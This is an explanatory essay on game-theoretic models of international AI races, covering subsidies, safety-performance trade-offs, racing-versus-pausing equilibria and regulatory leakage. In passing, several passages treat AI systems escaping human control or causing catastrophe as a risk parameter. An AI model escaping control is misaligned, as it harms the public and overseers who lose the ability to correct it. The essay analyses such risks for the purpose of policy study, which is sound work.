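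The first claim applies to a symmetrical subsidy war, in which two governments lower their own firms' costs by the same amount. The second applies to a subsidy for only one competitor. Unless θ is low, a small subsidy makes a disaster more likely, but a very large one makes safety almost certain. The rival can then barely compete, so the subsidised competitor no longer has to put performance first and can use its cheap computing power for safety.

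Jensen and colleagues point out that this result depends on a fixed prize. A competitor that valued a better or earlier system for its own sake would keep pushing ahead even without a rival. Their model also assumes a single funder that wants safety and can set a different price for each competitor, whereas in a race between countries each government funds its own side. A huge subsidy would then increase spending on safety only if the other government let its firm drop out of the race. If that government matched the subsidy instead, both firms would face the same low price, and the first claim would apply again.

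### Which competitor to help

A government might defend a subsidy by arguing that its own firms are the most capable, or the most careful, and that the world is safer if they win. Jensen and colleagues tested both ideas by halving the price of computing power for one of two competitors.

In the first test, one competitor was twice as productive at improving performance. When θ is low, both competitors are willing to invest in safety, but helping the stronger one widens the gap and pushes the weaker one to cut corners, so it is better to help the weaker one. When θ is high, neither wants to spend much on safety, and helping the stronger one relieves some of the pressure on it. This agrees with Armstrong's result that a bigger lead is safer. But at the highest values of θ plotted, giving no subsidy was safer than helping either competitor. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the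 stronger competitor is better than helping the weaker one whenever θ is above −1, which covers almost every plausible case.

The argument for subsidizing a competitor because it is more careful is even weaker. Suppose one competitor knows how hard safety is and the other underestimates it. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the realistic competitor is safer when the other is extremely overconfident, but it can be the worse choice when the other is only somewhat overconfident. If either competitor can cause a disaster, subsidizing the realistic one may not be safer even when the other is extremely overconfident.

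Carefulness can also be defined as having more to lose from a disaster. Using that definition, Jensen and colleagues found many cases in which it was safer to subsidise the less careful competitor. Subsidising the careful one makes its reckless rival cut corners to keep up, and the careful one may be unable to offset the added danger. Subsidising the reckless one eases the pressure on it, and its careful rival gives up less safety in response than the reckless one would. With other parameter values, such as much more productive safety research, subsidising the careful competitor was better when θ was high. So knowing whose firms are the most careful is not enough for a government to claim that subsidising them makes AI safer.

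### What rivals know, and who is behind

In Armstrong's model the slightest lead decides the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states again choose how much performance to give up for safety, but the one with lower performance can still win. If state 1 leads by k in performance, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐᵏ), where m is decisiveness and e is here the base of natural logarithms. A lead of 0.1 gives it a 52 per cent chance when m is 1 and a 65 per cent chance when m is 6. Decisiveness is different from the winner's advantage, so a government that rightly believes winning matters enormously can still be wrong to think that a small lead secures the win.

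Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting safety then does more to improve a state's chance of winning. It also determines whether openness helps. When states learn each other's capabilities, they relax if they are far apart but cut safety sharply if they are close together. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness is safer than secrecy unless decisiveness is high. In their main example, in which each state regards a rival's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster, secrecy becomes safer when decisiveness (m) rises above about 6.

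The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and in 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. A mistaken belief about being behind can therefore drive spending, although the model keeps each state's budget fixed and covers only how the state divides it.

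The danger also grows if the losing state can cause a disaster. Each state then controls less of the total risk, so it gains less from its own caution. This matters for AI because a country that comes second will probably still build and use its systems.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models how a race changes as states learn. In each period, two states decide whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. The closer a version is to the limit of a state's knowledge, the more likely it is to cause a disaster. A state that is behind will gamble on its most advanced version if enmity is high and its technology is good enough to have a real chance of winning. In that case, catching up makes the race safer, because the state can reach the same performance with a version it understands better. If either condition fails, the state that is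 behind holds back, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

Armstrong's warning against helping a country that is behind does not always apply. A subsidy that brings a distant country within reach of the leader may create a capable and frustrated rival, while one that closes the remaining gap may calm it. Stafford and colleagues do not recommend arming either side. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, and in their model it never raises the danger.

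Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind encourages risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that its 338 participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and this effect was robust. Participants who were behind also tended to choose it more than those who were ahead, but that difference was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. Both findings were exploratory. The experiment supported neither of its two preregistered hypotheses. Unsafe choices were no less common when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

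Stafford and colleagues also found that funding safety research can backfire. In one of their examples with low enmity, both states refrain from using their most powerful technology as long as each use has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If research reduces that chance to just below 17 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to use the technology at every stage, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. Further safety improvements beyond that point reduce the danger. Fudenberg and Koh, in contrast, found that faster progress in safety makes firms more inclined to slow down. In their model, the safe level of capability rises over time, so a firm that waits can expect to move ahead safely later.

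### When penalties for unsafe development help

A government can penalise unsafe development or reward safe development instead of changing the price of computing power. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, worked out when this would help. In their model, developers who skip precautions work v times as fast but risk a setback in which they lose everything. When the prize is large and can be won soon, whether intervention helps depends on which of three ranges the risk falls in.

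Suppose v is 1.5, the risk of a setback is 60 per cent, and a prize won in two-thirds of the time is worth 1.5 instead of 1. Two safe developers share the prize and get 0.5 each. Two unsafe developers each expect 0.3, which is half of 1.5 multiplied by the 40 per cent chance of avoiding a setback. An unsafe developer facing a safe one expects 0.6, and the safe one gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a penalty of more than 0.3 for unsafe development would make safety the best choice whatever the other developer does.

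The same payoffs produce different games at other levels of risk. When the risk is below 33 per cent (1 − 1/v), both developers do better if both are unsafe. Above about 67 per cent, the game becomes a stag hunt. Han and colleagues simulated a population in which developers copy whatever is succeeding, and found that unsafe development still spreads until the risk reaches 78 per cent (1 − 1/(3v)). They conclude that regulation is useful between 33 and 78 per cent, because above that range developers choose safety anyway, and below it a penalty only slows down work that benefits them all.

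That last conclusion depends on whose benefits count. Han and colleagues found the same ranges when competitors share the losses from a setback, but they measured welfare only by the competitors' average payoff. If a failure also hurts the public, a rule may be worthwhile even when the risk is well below 33 per cent.

A follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), compared penalties for unsafe developers with rewards for safe ones. Penalties can slow unsafe developers down, but they can also suppress innovation when the risk is low. Rewards avoid that problem and in several scenarios speed up development while keeping it safe. Another way to avoid over-regulation is to penalise only developers who promised to be safe and then broke the promise. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems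 with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports that this greatly reduces unsafe behaviour when the risk is moderate, without suppressing low-risk innovation.

### How large the trade-off is

None of these papers measures the safety-performance trade-off. Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces performance by exactly one unit. Jensen and colleagues report results for a range of values of θ. They cite one relevant measurement, a 2022 study in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved at similar rates as the models grew. This suggests that α and β could be close, which would put the threshold near θ = 1, but it does not establish the value of θ itself.

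Developers' accounts show how much they spend on safety, but not what more spending would achieve. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety work took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing in one week of 2026. The share could be this low because safety work needs little computing power, because competition discourages it, or because more computing power would not help much.

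In the same paper, Gan questions whether safety work has to slow a developer down. A developer can take computing power for safety from what it uses to serve customers, and keep its capability research going at full pace. In Gan's main scenario, this cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any advance, although customers get less service for a time. Those percentages depend on assumptions about the risks and about how much safety research achieves. Gan also notes that some safety work advances capability, so a developer gives up less by doing it, but this may speed up the race.

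Customers may also pay more for safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build products on a model bear some of the costs when it fails, so the model's provider can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among those firms generally raises the provider's investment in safety. This would make θ low or even negative, at least for failures that customers notice and that cost them money. Customers have much less reason to pay to prevent a catastrophe that would mainly harm other people.

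*Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests the opposite. It argues that the cost of automating a task falls with computing power, while the cost of checking the result depends on scarce human time and falls more slowly. In Jensen's terms, α would then be much smaller than β. If α were 0.1 and β 0.5, cheaper computing power would make AI less safe at any θ above 0.2. This argument is also theoretical, and it would be weaker if AI systems could reliably check other AI systems.

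The time available for safety research may matter more than the amount spent on it. In his paper on racing labs, Gan considers three labs that race through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months. He estimates that requiring each lab to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety, instead of 5 per cent, would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent. If a common rule on research effort stretched that stage to 69 months instead, the chance would fall to 4 per cent, because safety knowledge would have longer to build up before the most capable systems arrived. These numbers come from a scenario, not data. But if the comparison is even roughly right, a subsidy that shortens the race can do serious harm without reducing any developer's safety budget.

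## How to tell whether racing is the only equilibrium

A dangerous race can give governments a reason to stop racing. A government that fears a disaster enough will hold back whatever its rival does, while one that fears it less may hold back only if its rival does too. To tell which case applies, an analyst has to estimate how much a country gains by coming first, how bad a disaster would be, and how much each country's conduct adds to the risk.

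### Two comparisons

Suppose two equally capable countries can each race or pause. A country that pauses takes as much time as safety requires, so if both pause, both still reach the technology and each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, it comes first. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe second place is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a disaster, each country loses C and neither gets a prize. The probability of disaster is zero if both pause, 15 per cent if one races and 25 per cent if both do. These figures are illustrative.

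If W is 1, second place is worth nothing, and country A's payoffs are as follows. B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| A's payoff when W = 1 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| **A races** | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.375 − 0.25C |

If B pauses, A does better by pausing when 0.5 > 0.85 − 0.15C, or C > 2.33. If B races, A does better by pausing when −0.15C > 0.375 − 0.25C, or C > 3.75. Racing is therefore the only equilibrium when C is below 2.33. Between 2.33 and 3.75, each country does best by copying the other, so joint racing and joint pausing are both equilibria. Above 3.75, both countries pause.

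The same steps with W at 0.4 give much lower thresholds. A joint pause is now worth 0.8 to each country, so pausing is the best response to a pausing rival when C is above 0.33. Against a racing rival, pausing gives 0.51 − 0.15C and racing gives 0.6 − 0.25C, so pausing is better when C is above 0.9.

| Winner's advantage | Only racing | Racing and pausing | Only pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **W = 1** | C below 2.33 | 2.33 to 3.75 | above 3.75 |
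| **W = 0.4** | C below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.9 | above 0.9 |

For any W, the two thresholds are 3.33W − 1 and 4.75W − 1. Both countries are always better off if they both pause than if they both race, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma below the lower threshold, a stag hunt between the two, and Harmony above the upper one.

C is measured from the value of total defeat, which is zero. A government that regards a disaster as no worse than total defeat has a C of 0, and with W at 1 it will race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might think this way and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

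The argument that "if we don't build it, they will" covers only the case in which the rival races, so it cannot show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The online essay *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the common reading of the argument as describing one.

Countries may race even when they expect to end up worse off than if they had lost safely. With W at 1, joint racing has a negative expected payoff once C is above 1.5, yet it remains the only equilibrium until C reaches 2.33. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar range the "suicide region" and concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That conclusion is right when racing is the only equilibrium, but when C is between 2.33 and 3.75, a voluntary pause can hold with the same payoffs if each country expects the other to keep to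 it.

How confident each country must be that the other will pause depends on C. With W at 1 and C at 2.5, A should pause only if it thinks B is at least 83 per cent likely to pause. The required confidence falls to 43 per cent when C is 3 and to about 13 per cent when C is 3.5.

### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

The range in which both outcomes are equilibria exists because a second racer adds less risk than the first, 10 percentage points rather than 15. If the second racer also added 15 points, both thresholds would be 3.33W − 1 and the range would disappear. If it added no risk, racing would always be the best response to a racing rival, however bad the disaster, because a country that paused would give up its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

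*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler game, in which two developers each decide whether to let AI systems improve themselves. The results match a game in which a developer gains 1 by going ahead but lowers both developers' payoffs by r. If the risks add up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when r is 3/4, while self-improvement is beneficial when r is 1/4 and harmful even to a developer that goes ahead alone when r is 3/2. If the second developer adds no further risk, the game with r at 3/2 becomes a stag hunt. The essay suggests that the truth is probably somewhere between these two assumptions about risk.

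How much risk a second racer adds depends on the kind of disaster. If two countries run separate systems that could each escape control, the total risk is close to the sum of the two risks. A second racer adds less if the main danger is a flaw in methods that both countries use, or if the first powerful system settles the outcome. Two governments could therefore agree about how bad a disaster would be but disagree about whether stopping alone would help.

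### How a lead changes the result

The illustration assumes that the countries are equally capable. Roussel and colleagues drop that assumption in a model of superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans in almost every economically relevant field. They ask when a moratorium, a temporary halt to its development, would serve a state's own interests. Their model has four variables: the capability gap between the states (Δ), the winner's advantage (W), the cost of losing control (C) and technological uncertainty (σ).

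If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), which is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1. A state that pauses can still win, unlike in the illustration. The probability of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced, whether or not the loser also raced, and zero if the winner paused.

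The 15 per cent figure is an assumption informed by surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38 to 51 per cent put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. They also note that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 per cent. These estimates make 15 per cent a reasonable value to try, but they do not measure the risk a state takes on by racing.

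The model has four "worlds", depending on what the two states do in equilibrium:

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Preemption:** both race, and this is the only equilibrium.
- **Trust:** joint racing and joint pausing are both equilibria.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Roussel and colleagues say that preemption dominates when states are nearly level, because states are then most tempted to speed up by cutting corners. Their formulas support part of this claim. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give the following results for different values of C.

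| Leader's advantage | Only joint racing | In between | Only joint pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Δ = 0** | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: both are equilibria | above 8.9 |
| **Δ = 0.1** | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3: both are equilibria | above 4.3 |
| **Δ = 0.2** | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses, the laggard races | above 3.6 |

Joint racing remains an equilibrium at higher values of C when the states are level than when one leads, because neither level state can slow down without giving up a good chance of winning. But level states can also sustain a joint pause once C is above 1.6. When one state has a small lead, a joint pause requires a C of at least 2.8, because the laggard is likely to lose if both pause, and it gains more from sprinting. Racing is therefore the only equilibrium over the widest range of C when one state is slightly ahead.

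According to Rendall and colleagues, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should race to build a healthy lead, then use part of it to make AI safe. In the model, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 pauses once C is above 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.6 (last row of the table). Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on already having a lead, because building one from near parity would mean racing through the stage at which racing is hardest to stop.

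A smaller winner's advantage makes a joint pause easier to sustain. At parity, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty has a larger effect. Raising σ to 0.2 while keeping W at 1 reduces the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but one of the states always wins in their formulas, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins. The model would need a separate outcome to allow for both states failing.

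### Restraint when safety improves over time

In the games above, each country decides once, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed at any time. The model has a safety threshold, which is the highest capability that carries no risk. A firm's top speed is 1, and the threshold rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Once the more capable firm goes above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid this risk by "pacing", which means advancing no faster than the threshold.

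A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms gain when they advance together. They summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard. If the risk is constant above the threshold, this is simply the rate at which disasters occur there. The result depends on two cutoffs:

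- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the growth in profit that two firms give up when both keep to the safe pace instead of racing. If the hazard is smaller than this, each firm would rather race forever than keep to the safe pace forever, and racing guarantees it at least the payoff it would get if both raced. The upper cutoff is the growth that a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is larger than this, the leader gains by returning to the safe pace for a while, even though the rival will use the time to catch up.

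In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which puts the firms in the middle range. A leader whose rival always races gets 0.3448 from racing and 0.3396 from slowing down until the rival draws level, a difference of about 1.5 per cent. Faster safety progress would make slowing down the better choice, since the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2 if g were 0.9.

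Stronger rivalry, meaning a higher β, makes joint pacing possible at lower levels of risk, because it lowers the first cutoff and leaves the second unchanged. The two firms gain less by racing together when each firm's progress reduces the other's profits more. In the illustration, by contrast, a higher W always makes restraint harder, because a lone racer takes the whole prize before its rival can respond.

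Fudenberg and Koh's model comes closer to the illustration when progress is hidden. In this version, a firm's internal systems become visible to its rival, and start to affect profits and risk, only after a lag L. A firm that abandons joint pacing can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races. In the middle range of hazard, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the figures above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest workable lag under their formula is about 0.6 units of time, where a unit is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09. A modest fall in the perceived danger can therefore make pacing unsustainable even if the lag stays the same.

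The players in this model are firms, so two features of their payoffs would have to change before the results could apply to the United States and China. Firms in the model count a disaster only as lost profit. A government would presumably also count the harm to its citizens, which would favour pacing. But a government that cares mainly about its relative position may see no gain when both countries advance, and the model excludes that case by assuming that α is larger than β.

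### Why analysts disagree about the game

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu call the AI arms race a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) also prefer the stag hunt but think the competition is not a race. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) describes two contests, one between the United States and China and another for everyone else. Most of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about the quantities in the test.

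| | Winner's advantage (W) | Disaster (C) |
|---|---|---|
| ***Some Simple Economics of AGI*** | High, because relative capability decides security | Left out of the payoff |
| **Katzke and Futerman** | Decisive | Severe, and a real possibility for any state that races |
| **Babic and Wong** | Low, because one country's use of AI does not use it up | A shared problem that gives countries a reason to cooperate |
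| **Späth** | High for two great powers, low for others | Not what separates the two contests |

Catalini, Hui and Wu leave the cost of disaster out of the payoff because they think governments see defeat by a rival as an immediate threat and loss of control as a later one. Some officials may see it that way. But a model that omits this cost cannot show that governments would still race if they took the danger seriously, which is the point in dispute.

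Katzke and Futerman accept the strongest assumption behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that the same assumption makes a race extremely dangerous. A rival might attack to prevent its own defeat. A technology able to overpower a great power's army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and the few people in charge of it could overturn a democracy from within. In the test, this assumption therefore raises both W and C.

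However, they do not always give C a high value. In one example, the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. The United States therefore builds, but it would hold back if it put the chance of China building below 10 per cent. Its decision depends on what it expects China to do, as in a stag hunt, even though it considers defeat and disaster equally bad.

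In the illustration, equally bad outcomes (W at 1 and C at 0) would produce a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's analysis differs because it assumes that states seek survival above all and that a successful agreement prevents anyone from building superintelligence, so each state stays secure. In the illustration and in Roussel's model, someone still wins after a pause. If a joint pause instead gave each country lasting security worth S, pausing would be the best response to a pausing rival when S is above 0.85, even with C at 0. A government that only wants to be safe may value that security at nearly 1, while one that wants supremacy will value it less. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has said it intends to pursue "global AI dominance", which fits poorly with the assumption that states seek only survival.

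Katzke and Futerman also claim that the confidence a state needs in its rival falls as the gap between joint cooperation and joint defection widens. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection, 2 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. (The printed table lists the column player's payoff first, but their text requires this reading.) A state with these payoffs should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to cooperate. But if a lone defector got 9 instead of 2, the required confidence would rise to 50 per cent, even though the gap between the two joint outcomes would be unchanged. A decisive advantage could make lone defection that attractive, so the claim holds only if the danger of racing alone is also high.

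Babic and Wong argue on economic grounds that countries can gain more together than alone. One country can exclude another from its AI models, as OpenAI did with Chinese users, but one country's use of a model does not stop others from using it. This is a good reason to think W is low for commercial uses. It has little bearing on military position, which countries cannot share, and even a technology that everyone can use at once may produce a prisoner's dilemma if the first user can harm the others.

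The Harvard economist Jason Furman makes a similar distinction. In *Who’ll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), he says that the race has no finish line and that most users will not need the best model, much as most drivers do not need a car that goes 500 miles an hour. Customers can also switch easily between AI systems, so one firm's lead need not lock in a market as it did in search or social networking. But he thinks that in cybersecurity and military espionage the second-best system may not work. A finance ministry and a defence ministry in the same government could therefore assign different values to W and both be right about their own field.

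Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), also treat the winner's advantage as essential to the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most cognitive work. If AGI does not give its first owner a decisive advantage, the losing countries can resist domination together and may catch up in time. They add that the case for racing requires another country to be racing or likely to start. This condition matters in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

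Most countries cannot win an AI race. Späth argues that AI is a "first-past-the-post" contest for the United States and China, while other states can get sufficient capabilities without building the most advanced models. Open models have repeatedly caught up with the best ones within months, which he calls the "rubber-band" dynamic. A country that will not come first whatever it does has little to gain from racing in the test's sense, though it may still have commercial reasons to subsidise AI. The rubber-band dynamic also weakens Späth's claim about the United States and China. If followers catch up within months, W is high between the two only if a lead of a few months makes a lasting difference.

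The game can also change as the technology develops. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a sequence of games and finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. Two analysts could therefore choose different games and both be right, because one may be describing today's contest over chips and markets and the other a later contest over superintelligence.

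### How the test can give the wrong answer

Governments act on the payoffs they perceive, and nobody can observe those payoffs directly. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control has risen. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which attracted more than 30,000 signatures, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit the same year. This is good evidence of public concern and some official concern, but weaker evidence about the choices of the governments that matter most. In the American statements from 2026 quoted earlier, the fear of losing the race comes first.

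A country's mistaken belief that its rival is racing can start a race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, and point out that the United States has loosened controls on exports of advanced chips, which a country committed to a race would not do. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the American account of a race. In a stag hunt, that belief would be enough to move both countries from the better equilibrium to the worse one. Both would then race, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma, so observers cannot tell from conduct alone which game the countries are in.

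Small changes in the estimates can also reverse the answer. With W at 1, the lower threshold in the illustration is 2.57 when a lone racer's risk is 14 per cent, 2.33 when it is 15 per cent and 2.13 when it is 16 per cent. Two analysts who agree that C is 2.3 could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one puts the risk at 15 per cent and the other at 16, a difference no survey could settle. The threshold rises to 9 when the risk is 5 per cent and to 49 when it is 1 per cent, so a government that races may care a great deal about a catastrophe but think it unlikely.

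The two countries may also hold different beliefs. Suppose that W is 1, and that A estimates C at 4 while B estimates it at 2. A pauses whatever B does, so B races and wins. If B's estimate rose to just 2.5, B would pause too, because it could count on A to pause. Persuading the less worried government can therefore achieve much more than persuading the already cautious one. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later work, along with domestic politics, such as the four-year election cycle that can lead an American government to put short-term gains first.

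The test compares a full pause with an unrestricted race, but most rules fall somewhere in between, so the most serious mistake is to apply its result to all regulation. Suppose both countries are racing, W is 1 and C is 2, so neither would ever pause. Country A considers a safety rule that would cut the chance of disaster from 25 to 23 per cent but also reduce its chance of winning if no disaster occurs. Without the rule, its expected payoff is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.125. With the rule, the payoff is 0.77v − 0.46, where v is its new chance of winning. A gains from adopting the rule alone as long as v stays above about 43.5 per cent, which is 6.5 percentage points below its original 50 per cent chance.

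## How competition between countries weakens national AI rules

How much a country loses by adopting a safety rule depends on how firms and other governments respond. The country's firms may lose sales or move abroad, and a foreign government may help its own firms take the business. Economists studying pollution have examined both responses for decades. They use the term leakage for the share of the activity a rule removes at home that reappears abroad.

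### A levy is a negative subsidy

In the earlier export illustration, one firm in each of two countries sells to buyers in a third, and government i pays its firm sᵢ per unit. This payment can also be negative. If sᵢ is −3, the firm pays the government a levy of 3 per unit. The same model therefore covers a government that promotes its AI industry and one that restrains it.

Suppose now that each unit sold, whichever firm makes it, does harm worth 1 to each of the two producing countries. National welfare becomes

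Wᵢ = qᵢ² − sᵢqᵢ − (q₁ + q₂),

and each government's best response is sᵢ = (9 − sⱼ)/4. The two best responses meet at a subsidy of 1.8, compared with 2.4 when the product was harmless. Both governments know that the product harms them, and both still pay their firms to make more of it.

| Policy | Country 1 | Country 2 | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither government acts | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Both pay 1.8 (equilibrium) | 3.68 | 3.68 | 9.2 |
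| Both levy 4.5 (best for the two together) | 12.5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| Country 1 levies 3, country 2 responds by paying 3 | −4 | 20 | 8 |

When country 1 alone levies a tax of 3, its firm's sales fall from the equilibrium level of 4.6 units to 1, while its rival's rise from 4.6 to 7. Firm 2 thus replaces two thirds of the output that firm 1 loses. Firms cause most of this leakage. Even if government 2 had kept its subsidy at 1.8, firm 2 would have replaced half of what firm 1 lost. Government 2 causes the rest by raising its subsidy to 3, because subsidizing is more profitable once firm 1 sells less. World output is then 8 units, the same as if neither government had acted.

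Smaller subsidy cuts reduce a country's welfare much less. If government 1 cuts its subsidy from 1.8 to 1.5, its country loses 0.02 in welfare if government 2 doesn't respond and about 0.23 if it does. In general, when a government is near its best response, a small policy change barely affects its own country's welfare if the rival doesn't react, so most of the loss comes from the rival's reaction.

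The governments respond only weakly to greater danger, because each ignores the harm to the other country and expects foreign producers to replace part of any output it cuts. If each unit of output harms each country by h, the equilibrium subsidy is (12 − 3h)/5, which reaches zero only when h is 4. Each country then gets −16, although a joint levy of 9 would give each 2.

The joint levy of 4.5 is only partly a safety measure, because the two governments would charge 3 even for a harmless product in order to share a monopoly profit. When the buyers' welfare is also counted, competition between governments in this model does little damage if the product is mildly harmful and a great deal if it is dangerous. If the buyers' country also suffers a harm of 1 per unit, total welfare in the three countries is highest at an output of 9, and competition produces 9.2. Each increase of 1 in h, the harm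 per unit in each country, lowers the best output by 3 but the equilibrium output by only 0.4. When h is 3, the best output is 3 and the equilibrium output is 8.4.

A government's incentive to weaken its rules also depends on where the harm occurs. Kennedy (1994), in *Equilibrium Pollution Taxes in Open Economies with Imperfect Competition*, separated two motives that distort pollution taxes. Governments lower them to capture foreign profits, and raise them to push polluting production into other countries. The second motive applies only when the harm stays where production takes place. In the illustration, if each unit did all its harm of 2 in the country that made it, the equilibrium subsidy would be zero instead of 1.8. This suggests that a government will be more willing to restrict a data centre that strains the country's own water supply than a model that could cause a disaster anywhere.

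### Why a safety rule differs from a levy

Complying with a safety rule uses up resources instead of raising revenue as a levy does. If country 1 replaced its levy of 3 with a rule that added 3 to the cost of each unit, both firms would sell the same amounts as before, but country 1 would get −7 instead of −4 because it would lose the levy's revenue. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest using such revenue to pay for auditors and other oversight, which governments often struggle to fund. They also warn that taxing electricity or water could lead AI companies to move their computing abroad.

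A rule can make up for its cost by making each unit safer. Suppose there are no subsidies, and a rule adds 0.3 to the cost of each unit and removes a fraction r of the harm each unit causes. If country 1 adopts the rule alone, its firm sells 3.8 units, its rival sells 4.1, and country 1 gets 6.54 + 3.8r. Country 1 gets 8 without the rule, so it gains from adopting the rule alone if the rule removes more than about 38 per cent of the harm. If both countries adopt the rule, each gets 7.41 + 7.8r, so both gain if the rule removes more than about 8 per cent.

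Competition therefore leaves the most effective rules in place but discourages moderately effective ones. A rule that removes half the harm is worth adopting despite this disadvantage, whatever the other country does. A rule that removes a fifth of the harm would benefit both countries if both adopted it, but neither will adopt it alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which two governments could face over some rules but not others.

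Weak rules can also serve as a hidden subsidy for exporters. *Strategic Environmental-Policy and International-Trade* (Barrett, 1994) showed that governments may set standards so low that preventing a little more pollution would cost less than the damage that pollution does. It also found that weak standards are a less efficient way to help exporters than a subsidy for exports or research.

So a government that wants its AI firms to win sales would do better to regulate them properly and subsidize them openly. Anyone who argues for deregulation on competitive grounds has to explain why the government cannot do that. They could answer that trade rules ban export subsidies, that raising public money is expensive, or that voters can see a subsidy in the budget more easily than a risk. Barrett also found that strong standards may be the better commercial policy under other forms of competition,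 which fits the earlier result for firms that compete on price.

### When competition between governments is efficient

In regulatory competition, governments set rules to attract or keep firms that could operate elsewhere. The usual fear is a race to the bottom, in which each government relaxes its standards to attract investment and all end up with lower standards than they want. *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* describes this race as a prisoner's dilemma and distinguishes it from cross-border harm. Governments can race to the bottom even when all pollution stays within their borders, and cross-border harm can weaken rules even when firms cannot move. Both problems affect AI regulation, and solving one would not solve the other.

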